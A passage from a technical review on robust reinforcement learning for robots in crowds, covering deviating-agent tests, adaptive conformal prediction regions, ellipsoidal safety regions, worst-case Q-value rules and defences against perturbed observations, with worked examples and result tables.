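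Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used three deviating policies. The random policy picks any action, like an agent with a faulty actuator. The greedy policy picks the action with the lowest Q-value or, if there are no Q-values, the action the expected policy is least likely to take. The learned policy is trained to reduce the team's reward, so it can plan several steps ahead. They applied each policy either to all agents with ε = 0.1 or to a single agent with ε = 0.2. However, for a single agent with the learned policy, the paper's appendix gives a probability of 1, which would mean the agent never follows the expected policy.

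#### What 82,620 experiments found

The study covered 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of quadrotors, traffic and power grids. Li and colleagues trained teams without disturbances, using three algorithms and 34 configurations. They then tested the teams with the six kinds of policy deviation, six kinds of observation error and changes to the environment.

Success against one kind of disturbance was a poor guide to success against another. Results for different observation errors tended to agree, as did results for different policy deviations, but agreement between these two groups was significantly weaker. Teams that coped well with small deviations by everyone did not necessarily cope with larger deviations by one member. Li and colleagues call these abilities uncorrelated, although their statistical tests show only that the correlations are weaker. A designer who uses a position radius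 to guard against odd behaviour, as in the CARRL experiment, still has to test it against such behaviour, because good results with noisy positions are not enough.

Robustness also depended on the training algorithm, with MADDPG handling deviating actions better and MAPPO and HAPPO handling observation errors better. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the random noise it adds to agents' actions throughout training, which gets each agent used to teammates that do not act exactly as intended.

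Teams that performed better without disturbances also tended to perform better under mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Longer training did not reliably improve robustness, which kept changing after performance without disturbances had levelled off. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing saved versions of a team under disturbances and keeping the best, rather than using the last one by default.

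They also measured recovery separately, by starting a new episode without disturbances from the state a disturbance had left. In one quadrotor task, a team still reached its goal among extra obstacles but overshot it when starting from such a state. A deviation can therefore keep reducing reward after the other agent has returned to normal, so tests should continue after the deviation ends.

Choosing the best training settings for each task improved performance under disturbances by an average of 35 percent and recovery by 60 percent. Li and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well the settings worked under these same disturbances, so the improvement could be smaller for kinds they did not test.

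### Choosing a description

The approaches differ mainly in how much the designer has to know about the other agents.

| Description | What the designer must know | What it covers | What caution costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider position set | No behaviour model, but a simulator with hostile agents to tune the radius | No defined range of behaviour | Wider detours, and missed goals at large radii |
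| Parts of a behaviour space | A rule that turns a measurable quantity into actions, and the limits of that quantity | Every value within the limits, if the rule is right | Waiting or detours until the belief settles, and longer with few parts |
| Minimum coverage set | The task's rewards, and roughly how many conventions exist | A best response to every partner, if the set is complete | Lower reward while the agent identifies its partner |
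| Bounded deviations | The expected policy and how often agents depart from it | Occasional departures, including harmful ones | Reward given up in every encounter, because ε does not shrink |

For the corridor robot, dividing the behaviour space is usually the best starting point. The robot doesn't know a pedestrian's policy in advance, but the gap the pedestrian leaves is easy to measure, and a few seconds of observation narrow the range of likely gaps. If the robot already has a trained network but no model of pedestrians, widening the position set is a quick improvement. Robots from the same fleet have a known policy, so bounded deviations from that policy suit them better.

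The designer can also combine a divided behaviour space with bounded deviations by giving every hypothesis about a pedestrian a small probability ε of actions it would otherwise rule out. Without ε, a single such action can permanently reduce the robot's belief in a hypothesis to zero if that belief is based on the product of the probabilities of past actions. Bernhard and Knoll avoided this problem by using the sum instead. With a small ε, the product also works, and one stumble by a pedestrian does not permanently rule out the correct hypothesis.

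The right size of ε depends on how often people do something the rule does not allow. The designer can estimate this rate from recordings of pedestrians, but ordinary recordings contain few emergencies. If nobody in 300 recorded encounters stepped in front of the robot, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Those people may also have been reacting to a more cautious version of the robot, so the designer needs new recordings after every substantial change to the robot's policy, as with conformal calibration runs.

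## Regions for where people will move

A robot can prepare for pedestrians' movements without describing how they choose their actions. It forecasts where each pedestrian will be, tracks the errors in its recent forecasts, and draws a region around each forecast position large enough to contain most errors. This needs no list of behaviour hypotheses, because the robot can measure the errors in metres without knowing why the pedestrian moved.

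A very simple option is a constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that people keep walking at their current speed and in the same direction, so a pedestrian moving at 1.2 metres per second is forecast to be 0.6 metres further on in half a second. Errors usually grow with the time ahead, so the region for each forecast time gets its own radius. Split conformal prediction could set these radii from recorded runs, but they may be too small in a crowd that moves differently from the recorded one. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radii while the robot is running.

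### Adaptive conformal inference, step by step

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method for forecasts of any kind. Their version adjusts the permitted miss rate and looks up the matching radius in a list of past errors. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the radius directly, which is simpler:

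1. Forecast the pedestrian's position and draw a circle of radius r around it.
2. Wait until the forecast time and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position.
3. If the distance is greater than r, the forecast is a miss, and r grows by η(1 − α). Otherwise it is a hit, and r shrinks by ηα.
4. Use the new radius for the next forecast.

Here α is the accepted miss rate and η is the learning rate. With α = 10 percent, a miss enlarges the radius nine times as much as a hit shrinks it, so the radius stays the same on average when one forecast in ten misses.

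Suppose that twice a second, the corridor robot forecasts where a pedestrian will be half a second later. The radius starts at 0.20 metres and η is 0.1 metres, so a miss adds 0.09 metres to the radius and a hit subtracts 0.01 metres.

| Update | Radius used | Actual error | Result | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.15 m | Hit | 0.19 m |
| 2 | 0.19 m | 0.26 m | Miss | 0.28 m |
| 3 | 0.28 m | 0.35 m | Miss | 0.37 m |
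| 4 | 0.37 m | 0.22 m | Hit | 0.36 m |
| 5 | 0.36 m | 0.30 m | Hit | 0.35 m |

A robot that forecasts several steps ahead has more to track, because it makes several new forecasts before it learns how accurate an earlier one was. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) uses a separate threshold for each number of steps ahead and extends the coverage bounds to these forecasts.

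### Weighting several learning rates

The learning rate η determines how quickly the radius adapts when the errors change. If the pedestrian starts to weave and the errors jump from 0.2 metres to 1 metre, a radius that starts at 0.2 metres misses 18 times in a row at η = 0.05, nine times at η = 0.1 and five times at η = 0.2. But at a high rate, each miss makes the radius overshoot. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which fast settings restore coverage quickly but can oscillate, while slow ones can leave coverage too low for a long time.

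Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoid choosing one rate in advance. Their method, DtACI, runs several copies of the update side by side, each with its own learning rate, and gives more weight to the copies that have recently done well. It measures this with the pinball loss, which for a radius is

- (1 − α) × the shortfall, if the error was greater than the radius
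- α × the excess, if the error was smaller.

At α = 10 percent, a radius that is 0.1 metres too small has a loss of 0.09, and one that is 0.1 metres too large has a loss of 0.01. After each forecast, DtACI multiplies every copy's weight by exp(−c × loss), where c is a constant, and then divides a small part of the total weight equally among the copies so that no weight shrinks to almost zero. The table shows this update for the five errors above, with c = 10 and without the equal division.

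| Learning rate | Radius after five updates | Total loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.325 m | 0.187 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.350 m | 0.152 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.300 m | 0.092 | 52% |

The fastest copy gets the most weight because its radius had already grown enough to cover the largest error. The robot can pick one radius at random according to the weights or use the weighted average of the radii, here 0.32 metres. Gibbs and Candès found almost no difference between the two methods.

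### What the long-run guarantee promises

The updates simply add up. After T forecasts, the radius equals its starting value plus η × (number of misses − αT). If there are too many misses, the radius eventually exceeds every error that can occur, and the misses stop. If there are too few, it shrinks until they start again. Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this into a bound. If no error exceeds b, the share of misses differs from α by at most

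(b + η)/(ηT).

The bound needs no assumption about how the errors arise, and the robot doesn't need to know b. With b = 1 metre and η = 0.1, the share of misses over 1,000 forecasts is within 1.1 percentage points of the target. Over 20 forecasts, or ten seconds in the example, the bound is 55 points, which is too loose to guarantee much about a single encounter in a corridor.

It also does not ensure coverage at any particular moment. A robot that used an infinite region for nine forecasts and an empty one for the tenth, and kept repeating this, would have exactly 90 percent coverage in the long run. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the data, only an infinite region can guarantee coverage at a given time. Misses are likely to cluster when somebody turns or stops suddenly, which may be when the robot most needs the region. Gibbs and Candès discuss a related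 criticism, that the method can reach the right average by alternating between regions that are much too large and much too small. DtACI did not do this in their tests, but its long-run coverage is exact only if the weighting constants shrink towards zero over time. Gibbs and Candès advise against shrinking them because it slows the response to sudden changes, and they accept a small bias instead.

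In the original version of the method, a series of misses can push the permitted miss rate below zero. The region then becomes infinite, which is another problem for robots. Adjusting the radius directly avoids this.

### Radii as an input and as a constraint

A learning agent can receive the radii as extra numbers in its observation. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) proposed policies that take conformal thresholds as input. But the agent may ignore them unless training encourages their use, so Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used the radii in a training constraint in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*.

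A simulated robot crossed a 12 × 12 metre area with 20 people. A pretrained network forecast each person's next five positions. DtACI kept a radius for each forecast position, using learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and a target coverage of 90 percent. The agent received all the forecasts and radii.

The constraint limits how far the robot enters the regions around the first two forecast positions. The robot has to stay at least its own radius plus the person's radius plus the calibrated radius away from each forecast position. If these are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 metres, the required distance is 0.9 metres, and a robot 0.7 metres from the forecast position intrudes by 0.2 metres. Coming within 0.25 metres of a person at their current position, measured edge to edge, also counts as an intrusion. The largest intrusion at each step becomes a cost, separate from the reward. During training, the weight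 on this cost rises while the average cost per episode is above a chosen limit and falls while it is below. Intrusions are much more frequent than collisions, so the agent gets more feedback than it would from a limit on collisions.

| Crowd | Success without radii | Radii as input | Radii as input and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.67% | 94.08% | 96.93% |
| 20% of people walk at up to 2 m/s | 74.19% | 76.96% | 87.17% |
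| People follow a different movement rule | 95.68% | 97.41% | 98.96% |
| People walk in groups | 71.07% | 83.12% | 94.13% |

Using the radii as input made little difference in the familiar crowd, where the gain of 1.4 points was about as large as the variation between training runs. The constraint helped more, especially with fast walkers and groups, but the robot still collided in about one in eight runs when some people walked fast. A constant-velocity forecast worked nearly as well as the network, with 96.03 percent success in the familiar crowd.

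The constraint also raised the robot's average time to the goal in the familiar crowd from 12.9 seconds without radii to 17.5 seconds. When Yao and colleagues relaxed the cost limit until the robot took 13.0 seconds, success fell to 93.76 percent, only about one percentage point above the agent without radii. Most of the improvement in that crowd therefore came from more cautious driving. The experiments also did not include an agent with the constraint and fixed radii, so they don't show how much adapting the radii contributed.

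The measured coverage was between 90.2 and 92.3 percent for all five forecast times, close to the target. Coverage was too low when a person first came into view, because the network had little movement to base its forecast on and the starting radii were too small. On a real robot, the radii took about three seconds to shrink after a person who had been walking in circles stopped.

The paper's formula for the pinball loss has its two weights swapped for a radius with 90 percent coverage. Implemented as printed, it would favour copies whose radii are too small.

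### Circles and ellipses

A circle allows the same error in every direction, but it is often harder to forecast how fast people will walk than which way. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres along the pedestrian's path and 0.15 metres across it. The ellipse that contains 95 percent of them has half-axes of 2.45 standard deviations, or 1.47 and 0.37 metres, and an area of

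π × 1.47 × 0.37 = 1.7 m².

A circle with the same coverage needs a radius of about 1.19 metres and has an area of 4.4 m². If the robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 0.3 metres, a robot passing to the side must keep their centres at least 1.79 metres apart with the circle, but only 0.97 metres with the ellipse. In a corridor, this difference can determine whether the robot is able to pass. Directly in front of the pedestrian, the ellipse is stricter because it extends 1.47 metres ahead, compared with 1.19 metres for the circle.

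Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, separate the ellipse's shape from its size. The shape comes from the person's past forecast errors. If e is an error with one entry for each direction, the method computes

M = (I + sum of eeᵀ over n past errors)/(n + 1)

and divides M, after a tiny correction for numerical stability, by the square root of its determinant. The result S describes only direction and proportions. Each new error gets the score √(eᵀS⁻¹e), and DtACI adjusts a threshold τ for these scores just as it adjusts the radius of a circle. The region's area is πτ².

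In the example, M approaches a diagonal matrix with entries 0.36 and 0.0225, so S has diagonal entries 4 and 0.25. An error of 0.6 metres then scores 0.3 along the path and 1.2 across it. An error of 0.15 metres across the path also scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.73 gives the 95 percent ellipse.

The shape takes time to learn because the identity matrix I acts like an earlier error of 1 metre in each direction. After ten errors of typical size, the ellipse is only about twice as long as wide, instead of four times as long. Old errors also count as much as new ones, so after a pedestrian turns a corner, the ellipse keeps pointing along the old path for a while.

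Li and colleagues tested the regions in two kinds of changed crowd, one crossing the robot's route and one merging into it. Compared with circles, the ellipses raised average coverage by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the crowd and the forecast time, and reduced the average area by 60 percent, from 0.885 to 0.352 m². Coverage was still 79 to 88 percent, below the 90 percent target in every case, and it could be much lower at single moments. Ten seconds into the runs with crossing crowds, the ellipses for one step ahead contained 74 percent of the true positions and the circles 52 percent.

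Part of the shortfall comes from a limit on the size of the regions. The deployed threshold cannot exceed 1, which keeps the regions from blocking the robot's way but also removes any guarantee of coverage when the errors are large. If both standard deviations in the example doubled, the 95 percent ellipse would need a threshold of 1.47. With the limit of 1, coverage would fall to 75 percent, and further misses could not enlarge the region. Circles reach such a limit sooner, since the circle in the original example already needs a radius of 1.19 metres. The limit may therefore also explain some of the ellipses' advantage in coverage.

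The new method improved success by 5.7 to 7.4 points over Yao and colleagues' method in changed crowds, but it also changed the training. The weight on the safety cost depends on the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes instead of all episodes. A version with this training but circular regions separates the effect of the training from that of the region shape.

| Changed crowd | Method of Yao and colleagues | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
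|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the robot's route | 70.64% | 72.32% | 77.68% |
| Merging into the route | 77.36% | 80.64% | 84.80% |
| Walking speeds change during the run | 69.76% | 74.48% | 75.44% |

The ellipses account for most of the gain when people cross or merge, but for less than one point when only their speed changes. In the familiar crowd, success rates hardly differed (97.76 against 97.28 percent). The robot with ellipses also spent more time where people were about to walk, as might be expected, since the ellipses let it pass closer.

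### Ellipses from the forecasting network

Many forecasting networks output a normal distribution for each future position, from which an ellipse can be drawn without any record of past errors. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) found in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that these ellipses often contain the wrong share of true positions. In two dimensions, ellipses of one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39, 86 and 99 percent of them. For Social-LSTM, a widely used network, the figures were 50, 72 and 84 percent on recordings of people outside a hotel. A robot that relied on the largest ellipse would have missed 16 percent of positions instead of 1 percent.

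One cause is the usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which combines the error of the mean with the size of the ellipse. A network can reduce this loss by improving the mean without learning a realistic spread. An earlier correction that penalised errors relative to the ellipse made the ellipse too large. On another set of recordings, its one-standard-deviation ellipse contained 90 percent of positions instead of 39 percent, so a planner using it would keep unnecessarily far away from people.

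Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced the loss with one that compares the whole distribution of relative errors with the chi-squared distribution it should follow, and added a term for the accuracy of the mean. They trained four networks on each of four sets of recordings, once with each loss, and gave the forecasts to a planner. The new loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The planner's success rate rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one. In the best case, success rose from 71 to 85 percent and collisions fell from 29 to 15 percent. Small improvements in calibration usually brought no benefit, and the robot often took longer to reach its goal.

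One network's average forecast error on a small dataset rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, but the planner's success rate also rose, from 80 to 91 percent. The usual accuracy score is therefore a poor way to choose a forecasting network for a robot. A designer could also combine the two approaches by taking the ellipse's shape from the network and its size from adaptive conformal inference. The ellipse could then turn with the pedestrian, and its size would no longer depend on the network's confidence.

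### When people react to the robot

Forecast errors depend partly on what the robot does. Suppose the forecasts assume that people walk straight on. If the corridor robot drives close to a pedestrian, the pedestrian steps half a metre aside, so the forecast is wrong and the radius grows. The robot then makes wider detours, so pedestrians have no reason to step aside. The errors shrink, so the radius does too, and the robot starts to drive close to people again.

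Here the radius and the policy depend on each other through people's reactions, the same kind of circular dependence that can invalidate calibration runs. Binny and Dixit call the change in behaviour an endogenous distribution shift, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls the loop a chicken-and-egg problem. Radii calibrated on people walking without a robot can therefore be wrong from the first encounter with one.

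The main experiments of Yao and colleagues avoided the problem because the simulated people ignored the robot. In a further test, agents trained among people who ignored them collided in 2.9 percent of runs with such people and in 0.1 percent of runs with people who made way. Agents trained among people who made way collided in 0.9 percent of runs with such people, but in 49.5 percent of runs with people who ignored them. These agents had learned to rely on others to avoid them, and the calibrated radii did not prevent the collisions. Training with people who ignore the robot is safer, since some real pedestrians are looking at their phones and may not notice it.

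Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, deal with reactions by simulating them before the robot moves:

1. Forecast everyone's positions and plan a path as if the forecasts were exact.
2. Simulate several times how the people would move if the robot followed this path.
3. Measure the forecast errors in these simulations and calculate a radius for each step ahead.
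4. Plan again with the new radii, and return to step 2 until the path and the radii settle or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.

With ten people, the true positions stayed within the radii for all five forecast steps in 93 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for radii calibrated in advance on a crowd without a robot. Two versions of adaptive conformal inference reached 89 and 91 percent. Higher coverage did not lead to more success, because the robot reached the goal in 96 to 99 of 100 runs with nearly every method.

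The formal guarantee applies only if the process settles, and it is weak for a crowd. The probability of avoiding everyone is at least 1 − α × people × steps. With α = 5 percent, ten people and five steps, this lower bound is below zero. A 95 percent guarantee would need α = 0.1 percent, which would make the radii much larger. The result also depends on the simulator, because the people in the tests followed the same collision-avoidance rule as those in the robot's simulations. This probably explains why one round of recalibration worked as well as ten. Real people may react differently, and the radii would then be wrong again.

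### Checking each plan before the robot moves

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee even when people react to the robot, because the bound holds for any sequence of errors, including those the robot causes. The regions can still become so large that no path avoids them, in which case a planner that treats them as strict limits finds no solution.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the regions as a filter instead. The planner first looks for a path to the goal, penalising paths that come close to the regions but not ruling them out. A separate program then checks whether the path keeps the required distance from every region. If it does not, the program checks a short list of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or braking in a turn. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. The robot carries out only the first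 command of the chosen path before planning again.

The share of steps at which the robot comes too close to somebody is then at most

α + r_T + the share of steps with an undetected pedestrian or no certified action.

The last term accounts for failures that calibration cannot fix, but the bound can be large. The term r_T shrinks slowly with the number of steps T and depends on a constant the designer chooses. With that constant at 1, r_T is still 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps. With it at 0.1, r_T is under 3 points, but a much smaller surplus of misses then makes the region infinite and leaves the robot without a certified action.

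The regions also grow with the number of people, because one threshold covers everyone's combined error. If the robot misjudges the position of each of 12 people by 0.2 metres, the combined error is 0.2 × √12, or 0.69 metres, and the check adds a margin of that size around every person.

In simulations with 4 to 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached the goal in at least 80 percent of runs and collided in at most 10 percent. With eight people walking towards the robot, CoCoNav took 39 seconds on average, while a planner with the original form of adaptive conformal inference took 102 seconds and never reached the goal within the time limit. Each setting had only ten runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little, but the gap between the two planners is too large to be chance.

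Most of that difference seems to come from avoiding infinite regions. In a separate comparison, the planner succeeded in 20 percent of runs with the original method and in all runs with either of two methods that adjust the radius directly, although 20 percent of those runs still included a collision. The check itself had a smaller effect, raising the average closest distance to a pedestrian from 0.52 to 0.56 metres and the travel time from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds.

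## Finding the right size: coverage against conservatism

Choosing the size of a safety region around a pedestrian is the same problem as choosing the size of an uncertainty set around a sensor reading. Calibration can give a set a chosen coverage, but it doesn't show which coverage is best. That depends on how much harm the uncovered errors do and how much return the agent gives up to guard against the covered ones. The designer can find the best coverage by testing several radii.

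### Sweeping the radius

A radius sweep has five steps:

1. List the errors the agent must withstand, in physical units. Include noise, constant biases and any tampering the robot would fail to detect. Do this before the tests, so that the results cannot influence the list.
2. Fix the shape of the set and the proportions between its radii. Then multiply all the radii by a common factor, starting at zero, which gives the ordinary rule.
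3. At each size, run the agent without errors, with realistic noise, and against an attacker who knows the agent's rule and radius. Record failures such as collisions as well as the return.
4. Rule out sizes with too many failures. Among the rest, choose the one with the highest average return, weighting each condition by how often it will occur.
5. Test the chosen size under conditions that played no part in the choice, such as a different building or a newly trained attacker. The best of 20 noisy averages is partly luck, so its original score is probably too high.

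The corridor problem is simple enough for an exact calculation. Suppose the robot's errors never exceed 0.2 metres in distance and 0.2 metres per second in speed, and the true gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 metres. As before, the detour is worth 7, and driving straight is worth 10 if the true gap is at least 0.5 metres and −50 otherwise. The noise in the table is equally likely to take any value within its limits, while the attacker always picks the most harmful errors.

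| Defence radius | Average return, no errors | With noise up to 0.2 | With an attacker, up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.25 | 6.01 | −5.90 |
| 0.1 | 8.80 | 8.38 | −0.65 |
| 0.15 | 8.58 | 8.52 | 3.40 |
| 0.2 | 8.35 | 8.35 | 7.45 |
| 0.3 | 7.90 | 7.90 | 7.00 |

Against the attacker, the best radius is 0.2, the same as the attacker's. With a smaller radius, the attacker can still make some dangerous gaps look safe. A larger radius adds detours without preventing any more collisions.

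With noise, the best radius is about 0.14. The measured gap can be up to 0.6 metres too large, but only if both errors are near their limits in the harmful direction, which rarely happens by chance. Driving straight is better than the detour when the collision risk is below 5 percent, and a radius of 0.14 sets the robot's threshold at exactly that risk. A set of this size contains only 49 percent of the errors, so requiring 95 percent coverage would make the robot more cautious than necessary.

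The choice also depends on how common attacks are. If the robot meets the attacker in more than about 4 percent of encounters and ordinary noise in the rest, a radius of 0.2 is better than 0.15.

### What the CARRL sweeps found

Everett and colleagues (2021) ran sweeps of this kind with CARRL. In cartpole, the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. An attack of size 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's reward from 200 to 105, and a defence radius of 0.1 restored it to 200. Uniform noise of up to 0.5 cut the reward to 145. At large defence radii, reward fell steeply whatever the size of the attack or noise.

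In Pong, the attacker shifted the ball's observed position down by up to seven pixels. The agent calculated its Q-values for the observed position and for each position above it, up to the defence radius, and took the action whose lowest Q-value was highest. Over 50 games per setting, reward peaked when the radius was close to the size of the attack. This defence relied on knowing that the attacker only moves the ball down, and an agent that did not know the direction would need a set twice as wide.

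In the pedestrian task, reward under attack or noise rose with the radius up to about 0.1 and dropped significantly beyond about 0.2. The best radius followed the size of the attack closely and the range of the noise less closely. Everett and colleagues explain that their attacker picks observations on the edge of its set, while uniform noise usually falls inside. In cartpole, the best radius was also close to the attack's size but below the range of uniform noise.

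These results probably overstate how well CARRL resists attacks, because the attacker did not adapt to the defence. It took one gradient step towards an observation that would make an ordinary agent choose its worst action. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) trained a separate attacker against each defence. In a highway-driving task, the trained attacker cut CARRL's score from 24.4 to 4.9, almost as low as the 3.7 of an undefended agent. On the Atari game BankHeist, however, CARRL's score only fell from 849 to 830. The attackers' radius was about 20 percent larger than the radius used to train the paper's own method, so the true state may sometimes have been outside CARRL's set.

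### Four causes of excess caution

When a worst-case agent performs poorly without observation errors, the designer should first run the same Q-values with the ordinary rule on true states. Venkatesh and colleagues include this test to tell an overly cautious rule from Q-values that cannot lead the agent to its goal. If the agent also does badly in this test, changing the uncertainty set will not help. If it does well, the excess caution has one or more of four causes.

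#### A set that is too large

If measured errors fill only the middle of the set, the radius is too large. The sweep confirms this if a smaller radius raises the return when observations have no errors and does not lower it when they do. In Pong, the agent compared exact Q-values for every ball position it considered, so loose bounds cannot explain the drop in reward at large radii.

Even with a correct radius, the agent considers states further from the true state than the observation can be. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, note that the worst state in the set can be up to 2ε from the true one, because the observation can be ε from the true state and the worst state another ε from the observation. They prove that, for a simplified version of their algorithm, the eventual loss is at most proportional to ε, but the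 bound is too loose to help choose a radius. At a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the effect of a 2ε error on a single step by about 20,000.

#### A wrong shape

The designer can test the set's shape by comparing two sets with the same coverage, such as a box and an ellipsoid. If the return is higher with the new shape, the old one was part of the problem. Recording the state that gives each action its lowest value helps to find the reason. If the robot keeps avoiding an action because its goal might have moved, the goal's radius should be zero. If the worst state combines two errors that never occur together, the set needs to account for their correlation.

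#### Loose network bounds

The gap between CARRL's lower bounds and the true minimum Q-values grows with the radius. In one example with a large radius, dense sampling found no Q-value below 0.3 for an action, but CARRL's bound was 0.16.

Everett and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing CARRL's calculation with a linear programme, which is slower but gives tighter bounds. At radii below 0.1, both methods chose the same action in more than 99 percent of steps over 60 episodes and earned nearly the same reward. Their choices diverged at larger radii. Loose bounds have much the same effect as a slightly larger radius. CARRL did slightly better than the linear programme when the radius was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large.

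The linear programme still gives only a bound, so agreement between the two methods does not prove that the action is right. When only two inputs are uncertain, as in the pedestrian task, the designer can calculate Q-values on a fine grid and compare the result with CARRL's choice. With more uncertain inputs, a tighter method such as α-CROWN can replace the grid. If the better calculation rarely changes the action, the cause is something other than a loose bound.

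#### Unfamiliar states

Everett and colleagues attribute the drop in reward at large radii in the pedestrian task partly to unreliable Q-values in unfamiliar states. A robot that keeps its distance from everyone sees pedestrians in positions that were rare in training.

To check for this, the designer can restart the simulator from states the cautious agent reached and compare the returns with the predicted Q-values. The test should use accurate observations and the ordinary rule, because the predictions assume both. If the predictions are much less accurate than in ordinary states, the agent needs more training data from such states. One way to collect it is to let the worst-case rule choose actions during training but keep the ordinary update for the Q-values, as Venkatesh and colleagues do in one of their methods.

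#### Why not make the obstacle bigger?

A simpler way to allow for errors in a pedestrian's position is to treat the pedestrian as larger. Everett and colleagues tried this in two examples and found it more conservative than CARRL. The network's Q-values for an enlarged pedestrian were lower than CARRL's lower bounds for a pedestrian of normal size at an uncertain position.

Enlarging the pedestrian blocks the whole region of possible positions for the rest of the encounter. CARRL instead considers one possible position at a time, and the Q-value for each is based on the assumption that the robot will see the pedestrian correctly from the next step on and can steer around it. The Q-values also reflect how other agents usually behave, including whether they help avoid collisions. If observation errors persist from step to step, the assumption of correct future observations is too optimistic,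 and the extra caution from enlarging the pedestrian may be useful.

### What robust training costs without errors

A worst-case rule can be switched off, but robust training changes the policy itself. Chen and colleagues report the rewards of four kinds of agent when nobody disturbs their observations:

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ordinary) | 3,472 ± 392 | 5,275 ± 1,586 | 3,887 ± 1,291 |
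| SA-PPO | 3,203 ± 379 | 4,320 ± 611 | 3,858 ± 1,244 |
| ATLA-PPO | 3,228 ± 635 | 4,267 ± 855 | 3,648 ± 1,241 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,358 ± 453 | 3,952 ± 566 | 4,271 ± 682 |

On HalfCheetah, the robust methods earned 18 to 25 percent less than PPO. On Hopper, the difference was only 3 to 8 percent, and on Walker2d, WocaR-PPO earned 10 percent more than PPO.

This comparison is not a controlled measurement of how much robustness reduces performance. Chen and colleagues trained the agents to test PD-NUUS, their method for setting radii. Each average comes from only four training runs, and the spread of PPO's results on HalfCheetah is larger than its lead over any of the robust methods. They also switched off reward normalisation, which the original programs use, and this may have affected some algorithms more than others. A controlled test would train one algorithm many times at each of several radii,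 starting at zero, and keep everything else the same.

Other experiments also suggest that how much reward robust methods lose without an attack depends on the task. In the 2024 tests by Belaire and colleagues, PPO earned 5,566 on HalfCheetah and the robust methods earned between 3,993 and 4,724. On Hopper and Walker2d, however, every robust method earned more than PPO even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues also found that robust training noticeably improved performance without an attacker in several environments.

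The training radius needs its own hyperparameter sweep. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong during training can make the task unsolvable, leaving the agent nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak produce little robustness.

### Narrowing the set with past observations

An agent can afford a worst-case rule more easily if it has fewer states to consider. Sun and Zheng's method, belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, uses earlier observations to rule states out:

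1. Start with every state that could have produced the first observation.
2. After each action, work out every state the environment could have reached from the states in the set.
3. When the next observation arrives, keep only those that could also have produced it.
4. Take the action whose lowest Q-value over the remaining states is highest.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing still near the corridor robot's path, and the robot measures the gap to within 0.2 metres. The first reading is 0.8 metres, so the gap is between 0.6 and 1.0. The next reading is 0.65. On its own, this reading would put the gap between 0.45 and 0.85 and force a detour. Together, the two readings put the gap between 0.6 and 0.85 metres, so the robot can drive straight on.

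If the pedestrian could have moved 0.15 metres in either direction between the readings, the first range widens to 0.45 to 1.15 metres. The wider range includes everything the second reading allows, so the robot makes the detour. Old observations help only if the robot can predict fairly well what has happened since.

Calculating the set exactly is usually impractical when states are continuous, so Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network to produce a group of likely true states from the history. They test it in a continuous grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. SA-DQN, listed in the table, is trained to keep its actions the same when observations change slightly.

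| Agent | No attack | PGD, radius 0.5 | PA-AD, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 157 | −53 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −68 |
| Worst-case rule with belief | 163 | 176 | 177 |

Under the PGD attack, the worst-case rule alone scored −71 and the state estimates alone scored 46, so the agent needed both. These are averages over only ten episodes, and some varied widely. The version with only the worst-case rule used Q-values from training with beliefs, which may have lowered its score.

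For Atari games, Sun and Zheng replaced the recurrent network with a diffusion model that cleans the images. This protected the agent well against noisy pixels but reduced its reward somewhat when there was no attack. In Freeway, ordinary DQN scored 34 without an attack, while their agent scored 28.8 or 31.2, depending on the diffusion model.

#### Problems with narrowing

A network's guesses may not include the true state. Venkatesh and colleagues avoided this in their first grid experiment by calculating the exact set, but the agent was still too cautious. In later tests on a continuous grid and cartpole, they used a box guaranteed to contain the true state. This required an exact model of how the system moves, which a real robot rarely has.

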